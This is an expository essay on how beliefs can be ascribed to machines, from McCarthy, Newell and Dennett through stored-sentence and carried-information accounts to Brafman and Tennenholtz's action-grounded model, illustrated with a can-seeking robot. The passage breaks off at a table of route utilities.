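# Grounding an artificial agent's beliefs in its observable actions

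## Describing a machine by its beliefs

A robot must find a small can that is at one of three positions, A, B or C. It can move in any direction and recognise a can from two metres away. An observer sees the robot set off to the left, along a line that will bring A and B into view, and says that it believes the can is at A or B. The computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz give this example in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (1995). They wanted to use such remarks to predict what a machine will do next.

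The remark is natural, but it is not obvious what would make it true, because the robot's program may contain nothing that anyone would label a belief. The robot may handle new information with what Brafman and Tennenholtz call "some complex assembler routine". To *ascribe* a belief to the robot is to describe it as having that belief, whether or not its makers designed any part of it to be a belief. A *mental-level model* describes the whole robot by its beliefs, its preferences and its way of choosing, and leaves out the program and the hardware.

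People routinely describe one another by their beliefs. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, two computer scientists and a philosopher each argued that this kind of description also suits machines, but they had different ideas about what it means to say that a machine believes something.

### McCarthy's case for ascription

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine, but perhaps never logically necessary, even for people. He thought beliefs were easiest to ascribe to simple machines of known structure, and he provocatively included thermostats, which started a long dispute. He expected the practice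 to be most useful for machines whose insides nobody understands well.

McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when the observer has its complete source code. He accepted that the code and the environment together determine what the program will do, and that anyone can find this out by simulating them, with no mention of belief. But the code does not show the program's current state, and what an outsider has learned about that state may be easiest to express as a belief. A simulation may also run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the surroundings that nobody has in usable form. Some general truths about a program's behaviour would not follow from any finite number of simulations.

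His other reasons concern the people who work with the program. They may find its beliefs and goals easier to follow than its code. Those beliefs and goals are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can often trace a fault by first asking what the program wrongly believes and then finding the code responsible. The difference between two programs may also be simplest to state as a difference in what they believe.

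*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* describes a time when the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which kept a controller from shutting off the hot water when it tried to. Describing the devices as believing and trying produced a sensible list of things to check. A plumber could have made the same list without those terms, which fits McCarthy's claim that ascription is helpful but perhaps never necessary.

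All six reasons depend on the observer's limits, which raises the question of whether beliefs are anything more than an observer's shorthand. In his draft notes *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy (1983) replied that belief is ascribed rather than intrinsic, and that there is nothing wrong with this. Physicists likewise ascribe momentum or entropy to a body because these quantities make sense of what people observe, though nobody observes them directly. A child can say that the dog Fido thinks the bone is in her left hand without having a definition of thinking. She has found that the idea accounts for more of her experience than either her memory of what the dog saw or her guess at what it will do.

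McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole scheme of belief ascriptions at once, and saw little point in looking for a definition of the form "X believes p if and only if...". According to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, a good scheme ascribes to the machine the obvious consequences of its beliefs. It keeps those beliefs as consistent as possible and has them change reasonably as observations come in. It also explains as much of the machine's behaviour as possible as doing what the machine believes will achieve its goals. Among schemes that do equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. None of the criteria requires the machine to store sentences. McCarthy also noted that they cannot guarantee that any scheme will meet them for a given machine, or that only one will.

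### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell reached a similar position from computer engineering. Engineers describe the same computer at several levels: electronic devices, circuits, logic, and the program, which he called the symbol level. People who work at one level can mostly ignore the levels below it, as programmers ignore circuits. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed one more level directly above the program, where the machine is an agent with goals, a body that can act, and knowledge.

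A single law governs behaviour there, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this principle yields its behaviour. (Philosophers would mostly say "belief" here. Newell said "knowledge" because people in AI take all knowledge to be liable to error.)

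He conceded that this might look like a perverse way to define knowledge. It works because the observer and the agent face the same surroundings. The observer takes on the agent's goals, looks at its surroundings, works out what to do, and predicts that the agent will do it. Suppose an observer can see that the can is at B and that the robot has just come within two metres of it with a clear view. The observer will expect the robot to turn towards B, and needs no theory of how it processes images to make that prediction.

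Describing a machine by its beliefs and goals is convenient, but it can fail to determine what the machine will do, a limitation Newell called radical incompleteness. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other a rival whom he will marry. The princess knows which is which. An observer could list everything she knows and wants and still be unable to say which door she chose. Newell thought whole ranges of behaviour may be like this, and that explaining them requires looking at the program.

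### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. The design stance leaves out the physics and assumes that the thing will work as its designers intended. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and expects it to act on those beliefs to further its goals. For example, the predictor might expect a chess computer not to take a knight because it knows that it would lose a rook in the exchange and does not want that.

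Dennett concluded from the success of this method that a system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word if the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. In his view, no further fact determines whether it has beliefs.

Newell, Dennett and McCarthy differed over how real the ascribed states are. Newell insisted that his levels are as real as anything else, so his proposal was a scientific hypothesis and could be wrong. He complained that Dennett's earlier writings made the levels depend on the observer. *True Believers* partly answers this complaint by saying that belief is perfectly objective, although only someone who adopts the predictive strategy can discern it. McCarthy seems to have worried least about the question. For him, it was enough that an ascription helped people understand the machine.

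### Three levels, and what each one asks of the observer

For practical purposes, the schemes are similar enough to share one set of names. At the physical level, a description of the robot includes its motors, wheels and voltages. At the program level, it includes code and data structures. At the mental level, it includes the robot's desire for the can and its belief that the can is at A or B.

Describing a robot physically requires knowing its mechanical structure, and describing it at the program level requires its program. An outsider often has neither. Brafman and Tennenholtz pointed out that a mental-level description can start from observable behaviour and some background knowledge. Following McCarthy, they recommended it even to someone who has the robot's C code, since it may be more intuitive or take less computation. They also expected it to suit machines in particular, because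 people build devices for a purpose and under certain assumptions, so a device acts as its designer's agent and reflects the designer's goals and beliefs.

The can-seeking robot raises a difficulty for the methods described so far. One of Dennett's working rules is to treat a system as believing all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Newell's observer likewise considers what the agent could find out from its position. Before the robot has seen anything, both methods attribute to it the belief that the can is at A, B or C. The observer who said "A or B" instead watched the robot veer left and inferred the belief from that movement. Newell's definition leaves room for such inferences, but the observer still needs to know when they are sound.

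### The grounding and adequacy questions

In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994) posed two questions that they considered fundamental and unresolved. The *grounding* question is where beliefs come from, or what links a system's program or hardware to the beliefs in a model of that system. The *adequacy* question is when we may treat a system as having beliefs at all.

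Without grounding, nobody can check whether a belief ascribed to a machine is right. Suppose a theory treats "believes" as a primitive term and never ties it to anything else. One observer writes that the robot believes the can is at A or B, and another writes that it believes the can is at B or C. Each belief is internally consistent, and each observer can correctly derive its logical consequences. But if no rule connects the belief to the robot's path, wiring or code, no observation counts for or against either ascription.

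The same gap makes the model useless for prediction. An observer who knows only that the robot wants the can and believes it is at A or B cannot predict whether the robot will go left or right. The observer also needs an account of how beliefs, wants and a way of choosing combine to produce a movement. McCarthy's comparison with momentum is helpful because momentum is not primitive; a physicist can calculate it from mass and velocity. A theory of ascribed belief needs some counterpart to that calculation.

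Even when a rule for ascribing beliefs is good, there may be no belief for it to ascribe. If a robot wanted the can but drove in circles around its starting point forever, it would do badly wherever the can stood. No belief about the can explains that behaviour, so either the robot has some other goal or this kind of model does not fit it.

Brafman and Tennenholtz ground an agent's beliefs in its actions. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997), the fullest statement of their theory, treats modelling an agent as a search for beliefs consistent with its behaviour and with whatever else the observer knows about it. Roughly, the agent's beliefs are those under which its actions would have been the best ones to take.

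### The robot's situation in more exact terms

*Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* first divides the world into an *agent* and its *environment*. The agent is the robot, which the theory describes only by the states it can be in and the actions it can take. The environment is everything else, which in this example means the can's position. The environment takes no actions, and the effect of each of the robot's actions depends only on the states of the robot and the environment. The theory can still account for chance and moving surroundings if the states are described in more detail.

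The robot's *local state* is everything that its memory and sensors register at a given moment. Here that means a reading of the robot's position and whether it has seen the can. The local state does not include the can's actual position.

A *possible world* is a joint state of robot and environment that can occur. It specifies where the robot is, where the can is, what the position reading is, and whether the robot has seen the can. If the position sensor is perfect, no possible world has a reading that differs from the true position. At the start there are three possible worlds, which differ only in whether the can is at A, B or C.

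A *protocol*, now often called a policy, is a function from the robot's local state (the state of its memory and sensors) to its next action. Because the local state is the only input, the robot must make the same move in any two worlds it cannot tell apart. For example, it cannot go left when the can is at A and right when the can is at C unless its local state differs between the two cases.

A *run* is a sequence of possible worlds that begins at one of the three starting worlds, with each later world produced by a robot action in the one before. Since actions have definite effects, a protocol and a starting world together determine a single run. For example, A is about 11 metres from the start and B is about 4 metres from A, so a robot following the protocol "go to A, and if the can is not there go on to B" travels about 11 metres if the can is at A and about 15 if it is at B.

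*Utility* is a number that expresses how desirable a run is from a given point onwards, with higher numbers for runs the agent prefers. The example arbitrarily sets utility to 30 minus the number of metres travelled to reach the can. "A, then B" scores 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. Going straight to B would score worse if the can is at A and better if it is at B, so the utilities alone don't determine which protocol the robot should follow. The choice also depends on which worlds the robot considers plausible.

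Until the robot has seen the can, its local state is the same whether the can is at A, B or C, so its information does not rule out C. Brafman and Tennenholtz say that a robot knows only what holds in every possible world that shares its local state. In their terms, then, the robot does not know that the can is at A or B. An observer who says that the robot *believes* the can is at A or B adds the claim that the robot disregards C anyway.

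## Beliefs as internal states: stored sentences and carried information

The robot may disregard position C because of something inside it. Perhaps its memory contains the sentence "the can is at A or B", and its planning routine uses that sentence to pick a route. An engineer could then learn what the robot believes by reading its memory, even before it moves. On this view, a belief is an internal state that the robot has whether or not anyone watches it act.

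### Sentences in a store

The simplest version of this view treats beliefs as sentences in a special region of memory, the belief base. Hadley, in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI*, calls this the syntactic theory. Only the sentences in the base count as beliefs. A robot whose base contains "Mary has a brother" does not therefore believe that Mary has a male sibling, because that sentence is a different string of symbols.

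This is too strict for most purposes. Suppose the robot's base contains "the can is at A or B" and "the can is not at A". If the robot can easily combine them, it seems right to say that it believes the can is at B. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, therefore gave the agent a stock of initial beliefs in some internal language and a deduction process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their logical consequences.

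The qualification matters because a popular alternative implies that every agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, however hard they are to discover. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. It follows because, in that alternative, an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it treats as possible, and if a statement is true in all those worlds, so is everything that follows from it.

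Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, objected that people do not use the word "believe" this way. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will insist that they already knew the answer, even if they had never considered the question. If asked about 97, they have to work it out, and they will say that they only now know the answer. Kaplan and Schubert wanted "belief" to cover what an agent can tell is true without conscious effort, given what it has learned.

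Their model gives each agent a *belief machine* with two operations. TELL takes the machine's present state and a sentence, and produces the machine's next state. The machine may or may not accept the sentence. ASK takes a state and a sentence and returns "yes" or "no" in a finite time. The agent believes a sentence φ when its machine is in a state S such that

ASK(S, φ) = yes.

Suppose an engineer TELLs the robot's machine that the can is at A or B, and then that it is not at A. If ASK now returns "yes" for "the can is at B", the robot believes that the can is at B. A weaker machine might return "no" after the same two inputs, and a robot with that machine would not have the belief. The definition does not depend on how the machine stores information. The machine could use diagrams, for example, as long as it accepts sentences and answers queries about them.

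Kaplan and Schubert were particularly interested in when one agent can work out another's beliefs by simulation. An observer who knows a few of the robot's beliefs takes a fresh copy of the robot's belief machine, TELLs it those beliefs, and ASKs about another sentence. If the copy returns "yes", the observer concludes that the robot believes that sentence too. The observer can be wrong if the robot has other beliefs, unknown to the observer, that would have prevented that answer.

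They proved that simulation never goes wrong in this way if the machine meets three conditions:

- TELLing the machine something it already believes leaves its set of beliefs unchanged.
- Any set of beliefs the machine can have is one it could also reach from its initial state through a finite series of inputs, accepting each one and never dropping an earlier belief.
- If the machine accepts such a series in one order, it accepts the series in every order and ends up with the same beliefs.

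The proof starts from the second condition, which implies that some series of inputs would reproduce the robot's full set of beliefs. Adding the few beliefs the observer knows about changes nothing, since the robot already has them. By the third condition, those few could have come first, as they do in the observer's simulation. The rest of the series then adds beliefs without removing any, so the robot believes everything the simulated machine believed after the first few inputs.

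The condition about order rules out some ordinary reasoning. For example, a machine might conclude that any can is at A unless it has information to the contrary. If it learns first that there is a can and then that A is empty, it forms the belief that the can is at A and has to drop it. If it learns these facts in the opposite order, it never forms that belief. A robot that disregards C may be using similar default reasoning, which Kaplan and Schubert left to separate work.

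A store of sentences can also be combined with possible worlds. Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, distinguish an agent's *explicit* beliefs, which are in its belief base, from its *implicit* beliefs, which follow from the base together with information that all the agents share. In their logic, the base determines which worlds are compatible with an agent's beliefs, namely those in which every sentence in the base is true. They were thinking of robots that work with people. Such a robot needs to represent what a person actually believes, which may be much less than she could infer with unlimited time.

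Some programming languages give agents a built-in store of beliefs. In AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, a programmer creates an agent by writing an initial belief base and a library of plans. The belief base is a set of simple statements that changes as the agent perceives its surroundings. Whether the agent believes anything beyond these statements depends on how its program uses them. *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* recommends that any logic of an agent's beliefs match the computation the agent performs. If the program only looks up statements in a database, the logic should not treat the agent as believing their consequences.

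Stored sentences therefore have advantages. The two observers who disagreed about whether the robot believed "A or B" or "B or C" could settle the matter by inspecting its stored sentences. Limited reasoning is easy to represent, and so is error, because the store can contain false sentences.

### What makes a store a belief store

Hadley noticed that the syntactic theory appears circular. It defines a belief as a sentence in the belief base, but "belief base" seems to mean the place where the agent keeps its beliefs. The sentence "the can is at A" might occur in several parts of a robot's memory, such as a log of what people have told it, a list of possibilities it has yet to check, or a record of what another robot believes. A programmer may have labelled one of these "beliefs", but could as easily have labelled another.

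Hadley suggested avoiding the circle by identifying the belief base as the region whose sentences the agent takes as grounds for action. The agent is usually willing to act as though those sentences are true. If a sentence is too abstract to act on directly, the agent is at least willing to use it as a premise in reasoning that leads to action, unless it wants to hide what it believes. For the can-seeking robot, the belief base would be the list its planner uses to choose a route.

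This gives action a significant role, but it does not reduce belief to outward behaviour. Whether the planner uses a sentence as a premise is a fact about the program, and someone who sees only the robot's path cannot check it directly. An engineer can still read the beliefs from the right list, but finding that list requires knowing what the robot does with it.

Interpreting the sentences may depend on action too. Hadley argued that an agent can act on the truth of a sentence only if it can draw consequences from it that mean something in its experience, which seems to require some ability to interpret the sentence. He observed that most AI treatments of belief skip this problem, probably because their builders expect human users to supply the meaning. If the planner sends the robot to position B whenever the robot's base contains "can at A", an engineer has good reason to conclude that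 "A" stands for position B in this robot's memory.

Many critics also complain that stored sentences are too fine-grained. They think believing that Mary has a brother is the same as believing that she has a male sibling, even for someone who would never use the second phrase. Hadley reported a modest defence, which is that some AI researchers adopt the syntactic approach only as an expedient for building systems that plan. A robot can make useful plans from its stored sentences even if another robot would word the same plans differently, although the two may have trouble communicating. The fine grain is occasionally an advantage, because a child may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Sam Clemens did, and these are different beliefs under the syntactic theory.

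None of this helps with a robot that stores no sentences. If tangled assembler code controls its motors, an engineer may search its memory and find nothing readable as a belief.

### Information carried by a state

A machine that stores no sentences can still carry information about its surroundings. Suppose a robot has a bumper switch that closes only when the robot touches something. While the switch is closed, the robot's state carries the information that it is touching something, even though the robot stores no sentence to that effect.

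Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, thought that researchers had a very limited conception of what it means for a machine to know a fact. They looked for a sentence in the machine that encoded the fact, or for sentences from which the machine's rules could derive it. He contrasted this with the *situated-automata* approach, which analyses knowledge through the relation between a machine's state and its surroundings. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's version, a designer writes a specification in what is essentially a logic of knowledge and then compiles it into a digital machine. The machine satisfies the specification and operates within provable time limits, but contains no symbolic expressions.

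Brafman and Tennenholtz based their own definition of knowledge on this approach and on work by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. Let *l* be the agent's local state and S the set of possible worlds. The worlds the agent cannot rule out are

PW(*l*) = {*w* in S : the agent's local state in *w* is *l*}.

The agent then *knows* exactly what holds in every world in PW(*l*).

In their example, Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the robot's position sensor is perfect. A reading *r* occurs only in worlds where the robot is at *r*, so the robot knows its own position. It does not know the can's position until it sees the can. If the sensor could be wrong by up to a metre, the robot would know only that it was within a metre of the reading.

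A robot's knowledge also depends on which worlds can occur. Suppose the robot drives past A, sees nothing, and continues until A is out of range. Its local state contains only its position and the fact that it has not seen the can. If it could have reached the same spot by a route that avoided A, then in some possible world it has the same local state but the can is at A, so it no longer knows that A is empty. But if its program always takes it past A on the way to that spot, no such world can occur, so the robot knows that A is empty even though it has no record of having checked.

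The definition therefore applies to any system whose states and surroundings an engineer can describe, including assembler code and even the bumper switch. But it also implies full logical omniscience. Since 97 is prime in every possible world, the definition says that every machine knows 97 is prime, including one with a single switch. This is tolerable as long as "knows" describes the information a state carries, and nobody takes it to mean that the machine could answer a question about 97.

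### Why this kind of knowledge cannot be false

Unlike stored sentences, carried information is also always true. PW(*l*) contains every world in which the agent has its actual local state, including the actual world, so anything that holds throughout PW(*l*) holds in the actual world.

Under this definition, therefore, the possibility of error reduces what a robot knows but never gives it a false belief. Suppose the can is at C and the robot sets off to search only A and B. By the definition, the robot does not know where the can is, though an observer would want to say that it mistakenly believes the can is at A or B. The same applies to a faulty sensor. If the sensor can read "B" when the robot is at A, then worlds with that misreading are possible, and a robot that reads "B" does not know that it is at B.

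An engineer could leave malfunctions out of the set of possible worlds. The robot would then count as knowing its position, but if the sensor failed, the actual situation would fall outside the model.

Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, define belief in terms of this notion of knowledge, reversing the traditional philosophical account of knowledge as justified true belief. They propose that belief is knowledge relative to an assumption, and they give several related definitions with complete sets of axioms for them. Applied to the robot, the basic idea is that it believes whatever holds in every world that it cannot rule out and in which the assumption is true.

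Assuming that the can is not at C leaves only the worlds where it is at A or B, so the robot believes that the can is at A or B. This belief is false if the can is at C. Similarly, under the assumption that its sensor works, a robot that reads "B" believes that it is at B, even if the sensor has slipped. The definition of knowledge did not allow for false beliefs like these.

Once the robot sees the can at C, it has no worlds left that fit its assumption that the can is not at C. Every statement is trivially true throughout an empty set of worlds, so the basic recipe would make the robot believe everything, including that the can is at A. A workable definition has to cover the case where the agent learns that its assumption is false.

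A bigger difficulty is that the robot's local state does not determine the assumption. Under the assumption that the can is not at A, the same robot in the same state believes that the can is at B or C. The two quarrelling observers could each pick the assumption that suits them, and the definition gives no way to decide which of them is right. Sometimes the robot's design gives a reason to choose one assumption. If the engineers built it for rooms where cans never stand at C, for example, an observer has reason to attribute that assumption to the robot. Otherwise, the observer needs other evidence of what the robot takes for granted, such as the routes it chooses.

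### When a message depends on its sender's beliefs

These questions became practical in the 1990s, when engineers wanted programs from different organisations to negotiate and cooperate in a common language. One such language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Another came from FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which published a library of standard message types and formally defined their meanings.

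The designers borrowed from speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats an utterance as an action, typically one meant to change the hearer's state of mind. They therefore defined messages by the mental states of the programs exchanging them. In an analysis of KQML that Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin proposed in 1994, a program S that *tells* a program R that X is true must believe X. S must also know that R wants to know that S believes X. Once the exchange is complete, R knows that S believes X.

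Such a standard is useful only if someone can check whether a program follows it. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked for a semantics that would let an independent observer determine whether a program conforms. Checking that messages have the right format is trivial, but checking that they have the right meaning is much harder, as Wooldridge (1999) explained when he restated the argument in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*.

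A rule that a program may send "inform φ" only if it believes φ constrains the sender. Engineers can treat this constraint as a specification and try to prove that a given program satisfies it, which is an ordinary problem of program verification. But the specification refers to belief, and nobody had a way to attribute beliefs of the sort FIPA had in mind to a given program, so the proof could not begin.

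*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) describes a legacy program inside a wrapper that lets it exchange KQML messages with newer agents. The wrapper may produce well-formed messages, but there is no precise definition of when the program believes anything, so nobody can prove or disprove that it tells other agents only what it believes.

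Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency *computationally grounded* if it has an interpretation in terms of some concrete model of computation. An ungrounded theory's theorems about belief may be correct as logic but cannot express properties of real systems.

Wooldridge had already tried one remedy in his 1999 paper, replacing belief with carried information. A program's local state consists of the point it has reached in its code and the contents of its memory. A program may send "inform φ" only if it knows φ, meaning that φ holds whenever the program is in its current local state. It may ask whether φ is true only if it knows neither φ nor its negation. The program does not need a database that contains φ. An engineer can use the programs to derive a logical formula describing their possible runs, then try to prove that the rules for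 messages follow from it. Wooldridge demonstrated this on a simple system and presented the language as a proof of concept.

This remedy has the same limits as carried information. A program can know only what is true, so it can properly inform others only of what is true. If the robot's position sensor slips and the robot wrongly reports that it is at B, it breaks the rule, even though people would ordinarily call this an honest mistake. A standard could perhaps allow for such mistakes by using belief relative to a published list of assumptions, such as that all sensors work, but its designers would have to agree on the list.

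Vieira and colleagues, including Wooldridge, instead kept belief and restricted the programs they considered. An earlier account of AgentSpeak had precisely defined what it means for an agent written in that language to believe, desire or intend something. They used this definition to specify how a message changes the agent that receives it, for example when another agent tells it that the can is at B. Whether the agent then does anything about the can depends on its plans and circumstances. As far as they knew, this was the first semantics for a language of this type that a real system used.

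AgentSpeak also provides an answer to Hadley's worry about circularity. Changes to an agent's belief base can trigger its plans, and a plan can query the base while it runs. The base gives the agent grounds for action because the language's designers made it work that way, and it would still do so if they had named it something else.

Vieira and colleagues acknowledged a drawback: the definition formally covers only AgentSpeak agents, though they expected the same ideas to be useful for other agent languages. It does not apply to the legacy program in its wrapper or to a can-seeking robot that runs on assembler code. Someone who wants to attribute a belief to either of them, while allowing that the belief may be false, has no belief base to read and no agreed assumption to rely on, but does have a record of what the program or robot did.

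## Beliefs as what an agent acts on: the argument and a formal definition

People infer beliefs from this kind of record all the time. If a commuter leaves home with an umbrella under a clear sky, her neighbour will assume she expects rain, without needing to know how her brain stores the forecast. Most people would say the umbrella is evidence of her belief, and that she would have the belief even if she had left the umbrella at home. Some philosophers go further and suggest that guiding action in this way is part of what makes something a belief.

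### Ramsey's bets and Stalnaker's dispositions

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far the believer is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that a belief is strong when it comes with a strong feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted.

The traditional way to measure this is to offer a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the can is at A and nothing otherwise. Someone who would pay at most 75p for it believes to a degree of about three quarters that the can is at A. Ramsey considered the method basically sound but inexact, partly because an extra pound matters more to some people than to others and partly because some people are especially keen or reluctant to gamble. He also noted that people bet all the time in everyday life. Anyone who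 goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they doubted it enough.

In one of his examples, the stake is a walk. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. Let *r* be the value to him of arriving at the right place, *w* the value of arriving at the wrong one, and *f*(*d*) the cost of walking a distance *d* to ask. If he asks, he gets *r* − *f*(*d*). If he carries on, and believes to degree *p* that he is on the right road, he can expect *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. These are equal at the greatest distance he would be willing to walk, so

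*p* = 1 − *f*(*d*) / (*r* − *w*).

For instance, if the right place is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one, and he would give up at most 2 units to make a detour, his degree of belief is 0.8.

To do this calculation, an observer must already know how much the traveller dislikes detours and wrong turnings. Ramsey therefore described how to work out a person's values first, from their choices between gambles. Each gamble depends on something that the person thinks is as likely to be true as false and doesn't otherwise care about.

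In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Richard Bradley describes Ramsey's partial belief as a basis or causal component of action. He says Ramsey was "no operationalist", meaning that Ramsey did not equate belief with the result of a measuring procedure, such as the bets someone would take. On this reading, a bet measures something in the bettor that helps to produce her choices. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading and treated degrees of belief as part of the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, and the laws of probability as a condition for that theory to be consistent. This later view is closer to what an observer of the can-seeking robot needs, because the robot may have no internal quantity for its movements to measure.

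Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984) gives a more general definition that does not require degrees of belief. Someone believes that *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if *p* and her other beliefs were true. She desires that *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about if her beliefs were true. Neither definition mentions sentences, so both can apply to a dog or a machine. They also allow for mistaken beliefs, since an agent may act in a way that would satisfy its desires if the can were at A, even though the can is somewhere else.

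The definitions of belief and desire refer to each other, so a movement indicates a belief only relative to a desire. If the robot wanted to avoid the can, for example, turning left might suggest that it believes the can is on the right. Stalnaker thought dispositions to act were not enough by themselves, so he added a condition about what normally causes a belief.

The phrase "tend to satisfy" in Stalnaker's definition also leaves open how to compare one action with another. If the can is at A or B, going to A and then B will find it, but so will going to B and then A. To infer a belief from one particular route, an observer has to compare it with other routes across several places where the can might be.

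### Levesque's computer believers

The comparison is easiest when a machine does nothing except answer questions. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe the agents in the computer scientist Hector Levesque's *Making Believers out of Computers* (1986) as a class whose actions are answers to queries. If such a machine's purpose is to answer correctly, and it answers "yes" when someone asks whether the can is at A or B, the observer can reasonably ascribe to it the belief that the can is in one of those places. This resembles Kaplan and Schubert's ASK operation, but ASK queries a belief machine inside the agent, whereas these answers are the agent's outward behaviour.

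Brafman and Tennenholtz considered Levesque's work important and close to their own, but they wanted to cover agents that can take any kind of action. The can-seeking robot can only move and cannot answer questions. To infer from a left turn where the robot believes the can is, an observer must also assume what the robot wants and how it chooses when it is uncertain.

### Plausible worlds

In their 1997 paper, Brafman and Tennenholtz model the agent as a "qualitative decision maker" with beliefs, preferences and a decision strategy. The basic model has no degrees of belief. The agent either treats each world it cannot rule out as plausible or disregards it.

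A *belief assignment* is a function B that gives, for each local state *l*, the set of worlds that the agent treats as plausible in that state. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. This set must contain at least one world, and it can contain only worlds that the agent's information leaves open:

B(*l*) ⊆ PW(*l*), and B(*l*) is not empty.

Before the robot has seen the can, it cannot rule out any of the three positions, so the observer can choose among seven sets of plausible worlds: {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Choosing {A, B} amounts to saying that the robot believes the can is at A or B.

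Since B(*l*) is a subset of PW(*l*), the agent believes everything it knows. For example, once the robot has seen the can at C, PW(*l*) contains only worlds with the can at C. B(*l*) can then contain only such worlds, so the robot believes the can is at C. Since B(*l*) is never empty, the robot also cannot believe every statement, as it could under the basic recipe for belief relative to an assumption.

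Each plausible world must also be one the agent could have reached by following its own protocol. Suppose a robot has passed A and seen nothing. It might not *know* that A is empty if some other route could have brought it to the same spot without checking A. But if its own protocol always takes it past A, it must *believe* that A is empty.

Belief in this sense still implies logical omniscience, so the robot believes every consequence of "the can is at A or B", even those its program could never work out.

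Nothing so far connects B to the robot's movements. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that belief, defined this way, means little without the rest of the model. Unlike PW(*l*), which follows from the robot's sensors and surroundings, B(*l*) is meant to explain what the robot chooses, so the model must also describe how it chooses.

### From plausible worlds to a choice of route

The model also assigns utility to whole futures, so the robot's preferences are about how the rest of its search goes. Each protocol has one utility for each world. For example, going to A and then B has the utilities 19 and 15 calculated earlier.

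The *perceived outcome* of a protocol is the list of these numbers for the worlds the agent treats as plausible. If the plausible worlds are {A, B}, the perceived outcome of going to A and then B is (19, 15). The list has no entry for C, although the can may well be at C.

One route might give (19, 15) and another (13, 20), so the first is better if the can is at A and the second is better if it is at B. To choose between such routes, the model includes a *decision criterion*, a rule that picks the most preferred from a set of perceived outcomes. Brafman and Tennenholtz mention two such rules. *Maximin* picks the outcome with the best worst case, and the *principle of indifference* picks the one with the highest average. Both pick (19, 15) here, since its worst case is 15 against 13 and its average is 17 against 16.5.

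The *agency hypothesis* connects these parts to behaviour. Under this assumption, the agent in each local state follows an available protocol whose perceived outcome ranks highest according to the agent's decision criterion. This protocol need not be the best one for the actual world.

Brafman and Tennenholtz compare their project with machine learning, in which a program builds a model, such as a decision tree, from data to predict new cases. Any such method is biased towards some kinds of model. They call the agency hypothesis their "special bias" and justify it on the grounds that machines reflect their designers' purposes. An observer who adopts the hypothesis therefore looks only for descriptions on which the robot is rational, so she has assumed its rationality rather than discovered it.

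### Solving for the beliefs

With these definitions, ascribing beliefs becomes a search problem. The observer starts with:

- the context, which consists of the situations the agent might start in and the effects of its actions
- the agent's protocol
- its utility function
- its decision criterion

She then looks for a belief assignment that makes the agency hypothesis true. Under maximin, this means that the worst result of the agent's protocol P across the plausible worlds is at least as good as the worst result of any other available protocol P′. If *u*(*w*, P) is the utility of following P from world *w*, the condition for each local state *l* is

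min *u*(*w*, P) ≥ min *u*(*w*, P′) for every P′,

where both minima range over the worlds *w* in B(*l*).

Computer scientists call this kind of problem *constraint satisfaction*. It resembles drawing up a school timetable, where someone knows which teachers and rooms are available and must find times that break no rule. Here the thing to find is the set of plausible worlds.

To illustrate the search, suppose the robot has three routes. The left route goes to A first, then B, then C, and the right route visits them in the opposite order. The middle route goes to B first and tries A and C only if the can is not there. Each number in the table is 30 minus the number of metres the robot travels to reach the can. Only the 19 and the 15 in the left route's row come from Brafman and Tennenholtz. The other seven numbers are illustrative and do not match an exact floor plan.

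| Route | Can at A | Can at B | Can at C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 19 | 15 | 8 |
| Middle | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| Right | 8 | 15 | 19 |

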